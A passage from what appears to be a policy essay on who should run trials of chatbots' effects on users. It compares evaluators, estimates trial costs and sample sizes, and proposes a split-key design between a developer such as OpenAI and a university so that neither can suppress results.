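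| Public institutes | Thousands of volunteers | Over volunteers, unless a law or company gives them more | Free of companies, but answerable to a government | High, paid by taxpayers | Usually high |
| Auditors and evaluators | Whatever the law or contract opens | Usually none | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Mostly skilled staff | Limited by redactions |

Cost largely determines which questions outsiders can answer. The OpenAI and MIT trial paid each participant $100. At that rate, detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes 1,570 people per group and $314,000 in payments, which a university or a body like the UK AI Security Institute could afford. Detecting a rise in a severe outcome from 0.15% to 0.18% takes 287,000 people per group and about $57 million. A developer could randomly assign that many users to groups for almost nothing, but it would still have to find out what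 happened to them.

Universities and public institutes should therefore run trials of average effects, particularly on questions a company would rather avoid. Developers have to take part in studies of rare harm and of their own updates, but they don't have to control the results. OpenAI could assign users to two versions and give each user a random code. A university would invite them to a survey and hold the answers, without seeing their conversations. Once the survey closed, OpenAI would tell the university which version each code had received. Until then, neither would have both the answers and the assignments, so neither could stop the study because it disliked the result.

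The university would publish its analysis plan beforehand, and an evaluator inside the company could check that the assignment list was genuine and that nobody had altered either version. Public or pooled funding would keep the university from depending on OpenAI for its next grant. If a regulator also chose some of the questions, the company could not set the agenda as Meta did. European regulators would need new powers to do this.
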